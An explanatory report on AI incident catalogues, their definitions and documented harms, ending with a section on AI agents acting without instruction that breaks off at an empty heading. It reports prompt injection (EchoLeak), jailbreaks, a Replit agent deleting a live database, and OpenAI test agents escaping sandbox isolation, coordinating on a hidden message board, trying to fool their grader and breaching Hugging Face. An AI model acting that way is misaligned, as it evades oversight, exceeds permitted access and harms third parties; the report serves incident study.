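# AI incidents on record and not yet seen, and what safeguards must anticipate

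## What counts as an AI incident, and who keeps the records?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a facial recognition match leading police to arrest an innocent person. Since about 2020, a few organisations have kept public catalogues of these events, much as aviation authorities keep records of crashes, so that developers can learn what has already gone wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged three of the catalogues, removed duplicates, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

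That figure would change under a different definition of "incident", and several are in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that catalogues and regulators still disagreed on whether an event has to hurt anyone to count.

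### The vocabulary

The makers of the AI Incident Database (AIID), the first large catalogue, chose the word "incident" by ruling out alternatives, as they explain in slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. "Accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" do not name an event, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific.

In aviation, "incident" has a milder meaning than it does in AI. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the database, explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an aviation incident only raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident. Writers on AI use "incident" for events that cause harm, and some also use it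 for events that only risk harm.

A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm without luck or a late intervention. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. The term comes from computer security, where each disclosed weakness has its own number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A safeguard is any measure that makes an incident less likely, limits its harm or speeds recovery. Examples include a filter inside a chatbot and a bank's rule that staff must phone a customer before releasing a large transfer.

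### Three definitions and what they let in

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. "Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim without judging whether it is true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits "near harm" to events in which something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which built-in safeguards succeed.

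The AIID classifies risks that have not yet caused harm as "issues", separate from incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) created the category after the database's queue had filled with submissions that described a danger but no harm. One of its examples is a news story about an AI "prosecutor" under development in China. Another is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image recognition, which nobody had yet exploited.

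The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurs. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and training a model on proprietary data can be an incident even before the model is widely deployed. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is a hazard, and the paper explicitly includes near misses in this category.

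The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has a wider scope. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository also covers public controversies, as well as algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI.

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative, but a bank employee stops the transfer. The AIID would record this as an incident and the OECD as a hazard. AIAAIC would record it as an incident if it became public.

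| Catalogue | Someone suffers harm | Luck or an outsider prevents harm | A weakness exists, but no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Incident ("near harm") | Issue |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident, if public | Not settled by the definition |

Laws that oblige companies to report incidents mostly use narrower terms than any of these, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident".

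### How a record comes to exist

McGregor built the AI Incident Database (AIID) at the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose board includes both companies and non-profits. According to the database's account of its history, most of its early records came from a research assistant, Sam Yoon. Yoon drew keywords from links that two researchers had collected, searched Google for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation, now runs the database.

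Most contributors to the AIID submit news articles they happen to come across, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), though some set keyword alerts or use machine translation to search in other languages. An editor stores the article as a "report" and checks that it describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm, and that it gives enough evidence to support the claim. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

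The editor then checks whether the database already has the event. If it does, the editor adds the article to the existing incident. For example, a local newspaper's story about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a document from a regulator's later investigation belong to the same incident. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, already had 18 reports in 2020. If the event is new, the editor creates a new incident number, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, assigns a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems.

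Very few people keep these records. The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors together account for 156. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a handful of people have had time to read.

AIAAIC also relies on human curators. Charlie Pownall is behind the repository, and McGregor listed him in 2020 among the individuals keeping their own online lists of AI failures. The repository accepts submissions from the public and draws on published sources, and people then annotate the entries. *AI Harmonics* (2025) chose AIAAIC data partly because human experts had marked who each incident affected and what type of harm they suffered. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues,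 2024), the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues by 2024, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote new harm categories for it with over 25 volunteers, who labelled entries separately, compared their disagreements, and revised the definitions each week. The categories were meant for journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens to use, whereas most earlier schemes addressed policymakers and specialists.

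The OECD's monitor, known as AIM, replaces most of this labour with software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, clusters articles about the same happening. The monitor takes the clusters that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
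2. A small language model reads a summary of each cluster and discards what seems irrelevant. A larger model sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common verdict prevails. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as country, severity and affected groups, using three articles from different outlets.
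5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The OECD monitor's pipeline collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later coverage will probably be recorded as a separate event, so a court case that returns to the news after six months may well add a second entry for the same harm. The OECD also does not verify the articles' claims. Its definition of an incident requires actual harm, but in practice the monitor, like the AIID, records what someone has reported.

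The automated approach yields a much bigger catalogue. In the spring 2026 comparison in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. But the entries in all three catalogues describe events that the news media reported, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes, so the larger number does not mean a wider view of the world. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) makes this reliance explicit in its title, and tracks changes in media coverage across 14 themes.

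The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AIID, 1,600 at the latest count, and uses a language model to label each one by type of risk and cause and to rate the severity of the harm. This adds consistent labelling across the whole collection. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that human annotators had applied one scheme to only 214 of more than 750 incidents, and another to 188. The tracker's model makes mistakes, but it stores a short justification for every label, which helps people trace them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has so far spot-checked the labels but not validated them systematically, so the tracker's charts are more useful for finding patterns than for proving them.

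None of these catalogues requires an explanation of how a failure came about in an AI agent (a system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending messages). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is meant to fill this gap.

### Cases that strain the definitions

In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. When Copilot retrieved that email, it could follow the instructions, collect other data it had access to, and put the data in an outgoing request that the attacker could see. The user did not have to click on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National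 Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no case in which it had been exploited against customers.

EchoLeak is best described as a demonstrated capability, meaning a working attack with no known victim. Under the AIID's rules it looks like an issue rather than an incident, since Atherton and McGregor generally exclude a vulnerability until an attacker uses it or a real target comes credibly close to harm. It is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and AIAAIC's phrase "potentially causes harm" might cover it. Its high severity scores rate how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place. The subtitle of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), includes the phrase "real-world", which fairly describes the product but could lead readers to think that somebody lost data. The statement that there is no known victim comes from the vendor, and any victims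 may not know they have something to report, because the attack can take data without a click or a warning.

Incidents are also hard to count when one system fails the same way many times. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users gives one in ten thousand of them a wrong answer that harms them when they act on it. Those thousand harmed people could be recorded as a thousand incidents, as one, or as none if no journalist hears of them. The AIID handles repeated failures as "variants", which are distinct events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harms as an incident already on file. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because they expected generative models to increase the number of reports very steeply. Editors may still open a new incident when merging would hide something important, such as a different institution's response. The OECD monitor compares summaries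 of news events, so its count for a repeated failure depends on how many separate stories the press runs. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of one incident or many among the field's open problems. Until it is settled, a count of incidents cannot be converted into a count of victims.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how hard it can be to date and count AI incidents. Families were falsely accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, which would be the start of the incident, or when the harm to the families ended. They also found no clear way to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family.

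Some harms show up only in aggregate. A recommendation system might slightly widen an existing inequality across millions of people, none of whom could detect it in their own case. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to index such cases as incidents, but acknowledged that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. In the stricter 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the underlying events. Perset and Aranda include a "series of events" in their definition to cover small incidents that accumulate into a serious one. The OECD's monitor probably still misses slow, diffuse harms, because it starts from clusters of news articles and such harms may never produce one.

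### Sorting the evidence

Because the catalogues' labels do not match, it helps to sort evidence about AI failures by what people know of them. Some incidents happened and somebody recorded them. Others happened but are in no catalogue, perhaps because a company dealt with the matter quietly, or because a rejected job applicant never learned that software had made the decision. Some harms have been foreseen but not observed, such as, on present evidence, the theft of a customer's data through EchoLeak. Finally, there are failures that nobody has foreseen, so the only examples anyone can give are past failures that came as a surprise.

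These four categories sort the evidence but do not explain why AI systems fail. They are not fully parallel, because recorded and unrecorded incidents are particular events, whereas foreseen and unforeseen failures are types of event with no known instance. A case can also change category. If investigators discovered that someone had used EchoLeak against a company before Microsoft fixed it, a harm that had seemed only foreseen would turn out to have been an unrecorded incident, and it would become a recorded one once an editor recorded it in a database.

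## What harms from AI have been documented so far?

The recorded harms range from fake nude images of schoolgirls to a faulty formula that cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorted harms into six "mechanisms", or ways they come about, based on a close reading of more than 200 cases in the AIID.

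In three of the mechanisms, someone intends harm. A developer builds a harmful system (harm by design), a user uses an ordinary system to do harm (misuse), or an outsider subverts a system (an attack). The other three are unintentional. The system makes an error, the people supervising it fail to catch an error, or the system works as intended but harms people because of the setting in which an organisation uses it (what Hoffmann calls integration harm).

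Hoffmann then tried the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann had too little information about the AI system to tell harm by design from misuse. An incident can have several mechanisms. When police arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match, both the software and whoever should have checked the match have failed.

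### Harm by design

"Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, so they harm victims when they work as their developers intended. Hoffmann found dozens of AIID incidents involving fake intimate images, overwhelmingly of women and girls. Schools are a common setting. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July lists pornographic images that students in Tasmania reportedly made of female classmates, and others that allegedly circulated at a high school in Illinois.

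A filter inside a product doesn't help when the developer intends the product to do harm, so the safeguard has to come from outside. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Atherton lists two cases under the Act. In one, a man allegedly published hundreds of albums, so the law was applied only after a great deal of harm.

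Some fraudsters also use software built for fraud. Scam networks with about $75 million in proceeds reportedly used 007TG, a purportedly AI-powered platform. Another platform, KT, reportedly served a scam operation in Myanmar that forced a trafficked worker to take part.

Deliberate harm can be much less visible than this. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products. If the accusations are true, rival sellers lost sales, and few of them could have found out why.

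Documented harms also include those from military targeting systems, although armed forces may lawfully use such systems against combatants. Hoffmann cites the AI Incident Database's record of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly directed strikes in Gaza with a high rate of civilian casualties. The safeguards for these systems are rules about when to rely on them and an independent body that can investigate mistakes.

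### Misuse

In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about fraudsters who were impersonating him online with deepfake videos and fake accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts that the fraudsters persuaded fans, mostly older women, that they were talking to him privately, and some of the women sent money. One nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet the man she thought was Jin. The platforms had not removed the fake accounts in time, and Jin complained that the law had not kept up with such fakes.

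Fraudsters elsewhere do the same with the likenesses of local people. In Albania, a Facebook video reportedly used those of an emergency doctor and a journalist without permission to sell a "miracle" cream, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April. Similar videos in Kosovo and Bulgaria promoted remedies for high blood pressure and joint pain. People who believe these videos may lose money and delay proper treatment. Losses in individual cases range from about $2,000, in a voice-cloning fraud in India, to nearly $1 million, in an Ontario cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney.

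Scams often cannot be traced to the AI tool used to make them. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME magazine article, that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. In those cases, nobody can tell which company's filter failed or whether the company had one.

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualise photographs of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then restricted the image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. xAI was able to add this missing safeguard within weeks, but it was narrow. At the end of January, users reportedly asked Grok to "unredact"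 photographs of women and children from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and it generated images in response.

Misuse does not require generative AI. Social media software can remove a post automatically once enough users have reported it. Hoffmann writes that right-wing trolls exploited this on TikTok by reporting creators from minority groups en masse. TikTok had an appeal process as a safeguard, but even creators who won every appeal could be harmed, because penalties still grew with the number of reports and could end in the deletion of the account.

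### Attacks on AI systems

Most of the attacks Hoffmann found in the AIID were experiments by security researchers and harmed nobody. One showed that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car speed up and swerve towards oncoming traffic. In another, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers and addresses from its training data. Outside such experiments, attackers mostly used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Criminals have used them to obtain phishing emails and malware.

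More recent records describe actual losses. In May 2026, an X user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The same month, people reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. In both cases, a system that took messages from strangers could also move money or help change who controlled an account, and apparently no separate check stopped it. Hoffmann advises developers to assume attackers will get past some part of the system, and never to let an essential action depend on a single input. For the trading bot, that could have meant asking the owner to confirm any large transfer.

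### AI failures

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person would get under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. It based the decision on a questionnaire about the person's health. When the state introduced the algorithm, many people's hours fell drastically although their needs had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the cause until a lawsuit forced them to look. The software was mishandling conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had got the hours wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. They had no affordable way to contest the result and have a person redo the calculation.

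COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a harder case to judge. US courts have used it when setting bail and sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people. It found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk twice as often as Black defendants. One judge admitted that the score had influenced a sentence, which was later reduced on appeal. Hoffmann concludes that COMPAS probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. The company behind COMPAS replied to ProPublica that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Statisticians later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet that standard and also have equal error rates. Unlike the Arkansas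 software, COMPAS therefore had no single bug to fix, and the courts would have had to decide which kind of fairness they wanted before adopting it.

Failures of self-driving vehicles are easier to see. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. Other Waymo cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, and one obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, a Hellobike robotaxi struck two pedestrians in December 2025. The city then suspended the service, which limited further harm. In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic during a system failure and stranded some of their passengers. Self-driving vehicles commonly stop when something goes wrong, but stopping on a busy road is also dangerous.

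AI's role in injuries involving medical devices is often disputed. Two patients had strokes, in 2022 and 2023, after sinus operations in which surgeons used a navigation system to guide their instruments. The records include allegations that the systems contributed to both strokes, and they identify the system in the 2023 case as TruDi, which is AI-enabled. Surgeon error can also cause such an injury, and a press report is rarely enough to determine whether the surgeon or the system was at fault.

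The same difficulty affects the records about chatbots and self-harm, because nobody can know how the people involved would have fared without the chatbot. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced and romanticised the suicidal thoughts of a Colorado man who died in November 2025. A California teenager reportedly died of an overdose after repeatedly asking a chatbot, allegedly ChatGPT, about drug use. Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced the delusions of a Florida user who later died by suicide.

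In some of these cases, the developer allegedly had a warning and did not act on it. Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, ChatGPT had flagged violent chats, but OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police. Detection is of little use unless somebody has decided how to respond.

Developers can also remove safeguards that work. In July 2025 xAI relaxed Grok's safety filters in an update, and soon afterwards the chatbot produced antisemitic abuse and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI took the content down and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

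### Failures of human oversight

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the software's errors, and sometimes this works. In February 2026, a clinician intervened after a purportedly AI-generated sepsis alert reportedly prompted a plan to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, whose body might have been unable to get rid of them.

In Britain the same kind of safeguard failed thousands of people. Immigrants could prove their English by passing TOEIC, a test run by ETS. To catch people who had sent someone else to sit the test, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of all recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about its accuracy. The reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable.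 The government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' behaviour to two well-known biases: automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both are hard to notice in a single decision, and apparently nobody at ETS looked at all the decisions together.

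A reviewer may also have good reason not to overrule the software. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require prescribers to consult the system, and police in some states can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore tend to follow the score, and some people with chronic pain have had trouble getting the medicine they need.

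Driver-assistance software controls the car while the driver watches the road, but people are bad at watching passively for long, and they often have too little time to take over. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found many crashes in which the software had handed back control less than a second before impact. No driver could have reacted in time, so the manufacturer's design had made its own safeguard, the driver, ineffective.

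Hoffmann counted at least eleven AIID incidents in which a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest, and classed them as AI failures. But a false match does little harm until an officer acts on it. After one such match, a Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota. Others reportedly led to the arrests of a woman in Maryland and a commercial crab fisherman in Florida. Police can guard against wrongful arrests by treating a match as a lead and looking for independent evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

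Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions that sound real. Lawyers can find these by looking up every case they cite, but many haven't. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, four lawyers were reportedly sanctioned over such citations. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors. Judges or opposing lawyers often catch these mistakes, though this takes up everyone's time. A more worrying case comes from India, where the National Company Law Tribunal itself reportedly relied on invented precedents in 2024.

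### Harm from integration

Starbucks used an algorithm to match employees' shifts to the number of customers it expected. The software worked as intended, but employees got schedules that changed constantly, often at short notice. Their hours varied so much from week to week that they could not count on a steady income or plan their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. The company had set the software to save money without considering employees' need for predictable hours.

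In Chicago, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, called ShotSpotter, harmed people who had no contact with it and would have had no reason to suspect it was involved. The police introduced it in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Because officers were busy with these alerts, the police responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest.

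For cases like these, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before deployment, in which the organisation consults the people the system will affect. This would probably have helped at Starbucks, where any employee could have pointed out the problem. The benefit is less clear in Chicago, where researchers discovered the effect on emergency calls only when they compared response times across the city.

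Some integration harms affect very large numbers of people, each only slightly. An audit of Amazon found that searches for vaccine-related terms ranked products with misinformation above accurate ones, and that users who clicked on the misleading products then saw more of them. Hoffmann leaves out other slow harms, such as AI's energy use and the effect of over-reliance on AI on students' learning, because they rarely occur as separate incidents.

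### How many records, and of which kinds

According to Stanford HAI, the AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's automated monitor recorded a peak of 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. Its total, including hazards, was about 17,629 by September. The counts also depend on press attention, so a rise does not necessarily mean that danger is rising.

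In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which does not depend on press coverage, 8% of businesses reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. But among businesses that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

Atherton's two latest roundups show what the newest AIID records are about. Some of the themes in this table combine two of Atherton's.

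| Theme | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots, medical devices and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual imagery and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 |
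| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

These are the dates the records were entered, and many of the events happened earlier. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as frequencies. For example, 14 of the 25 political records from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton came across some manipulated election videos there and then searched back through older local news. Without those 14, the number of political records would have fallen from 16 to 11. The agent records include several cases of software acting outside its instructions.

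The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker provides the best breakdown of the database as a whole. In an earlier version, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents, and system failures and limitations for 22%. For 2025 alone, the malicious share was 57%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, and hardly any of the recent ones were cyberattacks. The same two categories are the largest in the current version, where about half of all incidents are labeled intentional and only 2% arose before the system was in use.

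Hoffmann, by contrast, found that most incidents were unintentional. The two results are closer than they look because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, whereas the MIT scheme puts discrimination in a separate category, which lowers the share of incidents it attributes to system failures. Hoffmann also allows one incident to count under several mechanisms.

The mix of reported incidents has changed considerably since 2021. The shares involving fraud and intentional harm have both risen every year, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. Booth, using the same labels, reports that malicious uses have grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind, and that incidents arising from people's interactions with chatbots have also increased. Self-driving cars, facial recognition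 and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023, but deepfake video has since outnumbered the three combined.

Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Deliberate disinformation, which the MIT scheme classifies separately under malicious actors, has grown. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has declined since 2021, but the number of these incidents may still have risen because the total is much larger.

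Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose software. The cases show that weak systems can do serious harm, but they cannot establish a correlation, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind were in use without incident. Deepfakes became more common as their quality and availability rapidly improved, which is evidence against Hoffmann's view.

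### How severe the worst events are

In the deadliest events on record, AI was at most one cause among several. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but many would not call the flight-control software involved AI. In February 2026 a deadly US strike hit a primary school in Iran, and reports implicated a purportedly AI-enabled targeting system. In February 2023 Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Tens of thousands died, but it is not known how many a warning would have saved.

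Recorded chatbot incidents also include deaths. According to the news site TechRound, the AIID lists 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in 2025, some involving self-harm, and the publication Cybernews considers this category the most severe. Several newer records include allegations that attackers consulted ChatGPT beforehand, including the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

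In the MIT tracker, the number of incidents with at least moderate harm in more than one category almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, growing faster than the total number of incidents. Only one incident caused direct environmental damage rated above "negligible".

The tracker's severity ratings are rough. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as closely as the experts had matched each other, though that is a low standard. The models were weakest at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, and four of the eight initially did worse than chance. The tracker now puts 5% of incidents in the Act's prohibited class and 26%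 in its high-risk class, compared with 3% and 35% in the earlier version. The current figures therefore deserve some caution.

Rating incidents one at a time also understates harms that accumulate. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told Booth that losses of privacy and erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and the AIID lists the bans as a single record.

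## What have AI agents done without being told to?

The scams and attacks described so far each involved a person who meant to do harm, or at least to break a rule. AI agents have also caused harm without such a person, while working on tasks they were given for ordinary reasons. In 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database. Most of the serious cases on record date from 2026 and happened during tests, often with some safeguards switched off so that developers could measure what a model could do. In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

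### The Hugging Face breach

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI gave them no direct internet access and meant to keep them apart, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages.

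OpenAI assumed that this service would not let agents out or let them talk to each other, and both assumptions were wrong. On 8 July an agent that was stuck on its task used the service to leave a request for help, and other agents found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

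About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters that normally block hacking.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

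Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the days of hacking that followed did not improve their scores.

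Instead, the agents looked for a way to fool the grader. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems.

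According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one server, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. They also copied some private data into datasets that anyone could open. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

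Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents were responsible, and only because they had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package service, and agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster the same day. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

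OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI closed the route they had used to gain administrator access and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. It then restarted the tests. The response leaders had not understood that the agents were communicating, and agents were using a new board within about a day.

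Afterwards OpenAI removed ExploitGym from use, locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, OpenAI now monitors its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

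OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The next incident may come with less warning, because OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour.

### What the agents seemed to want

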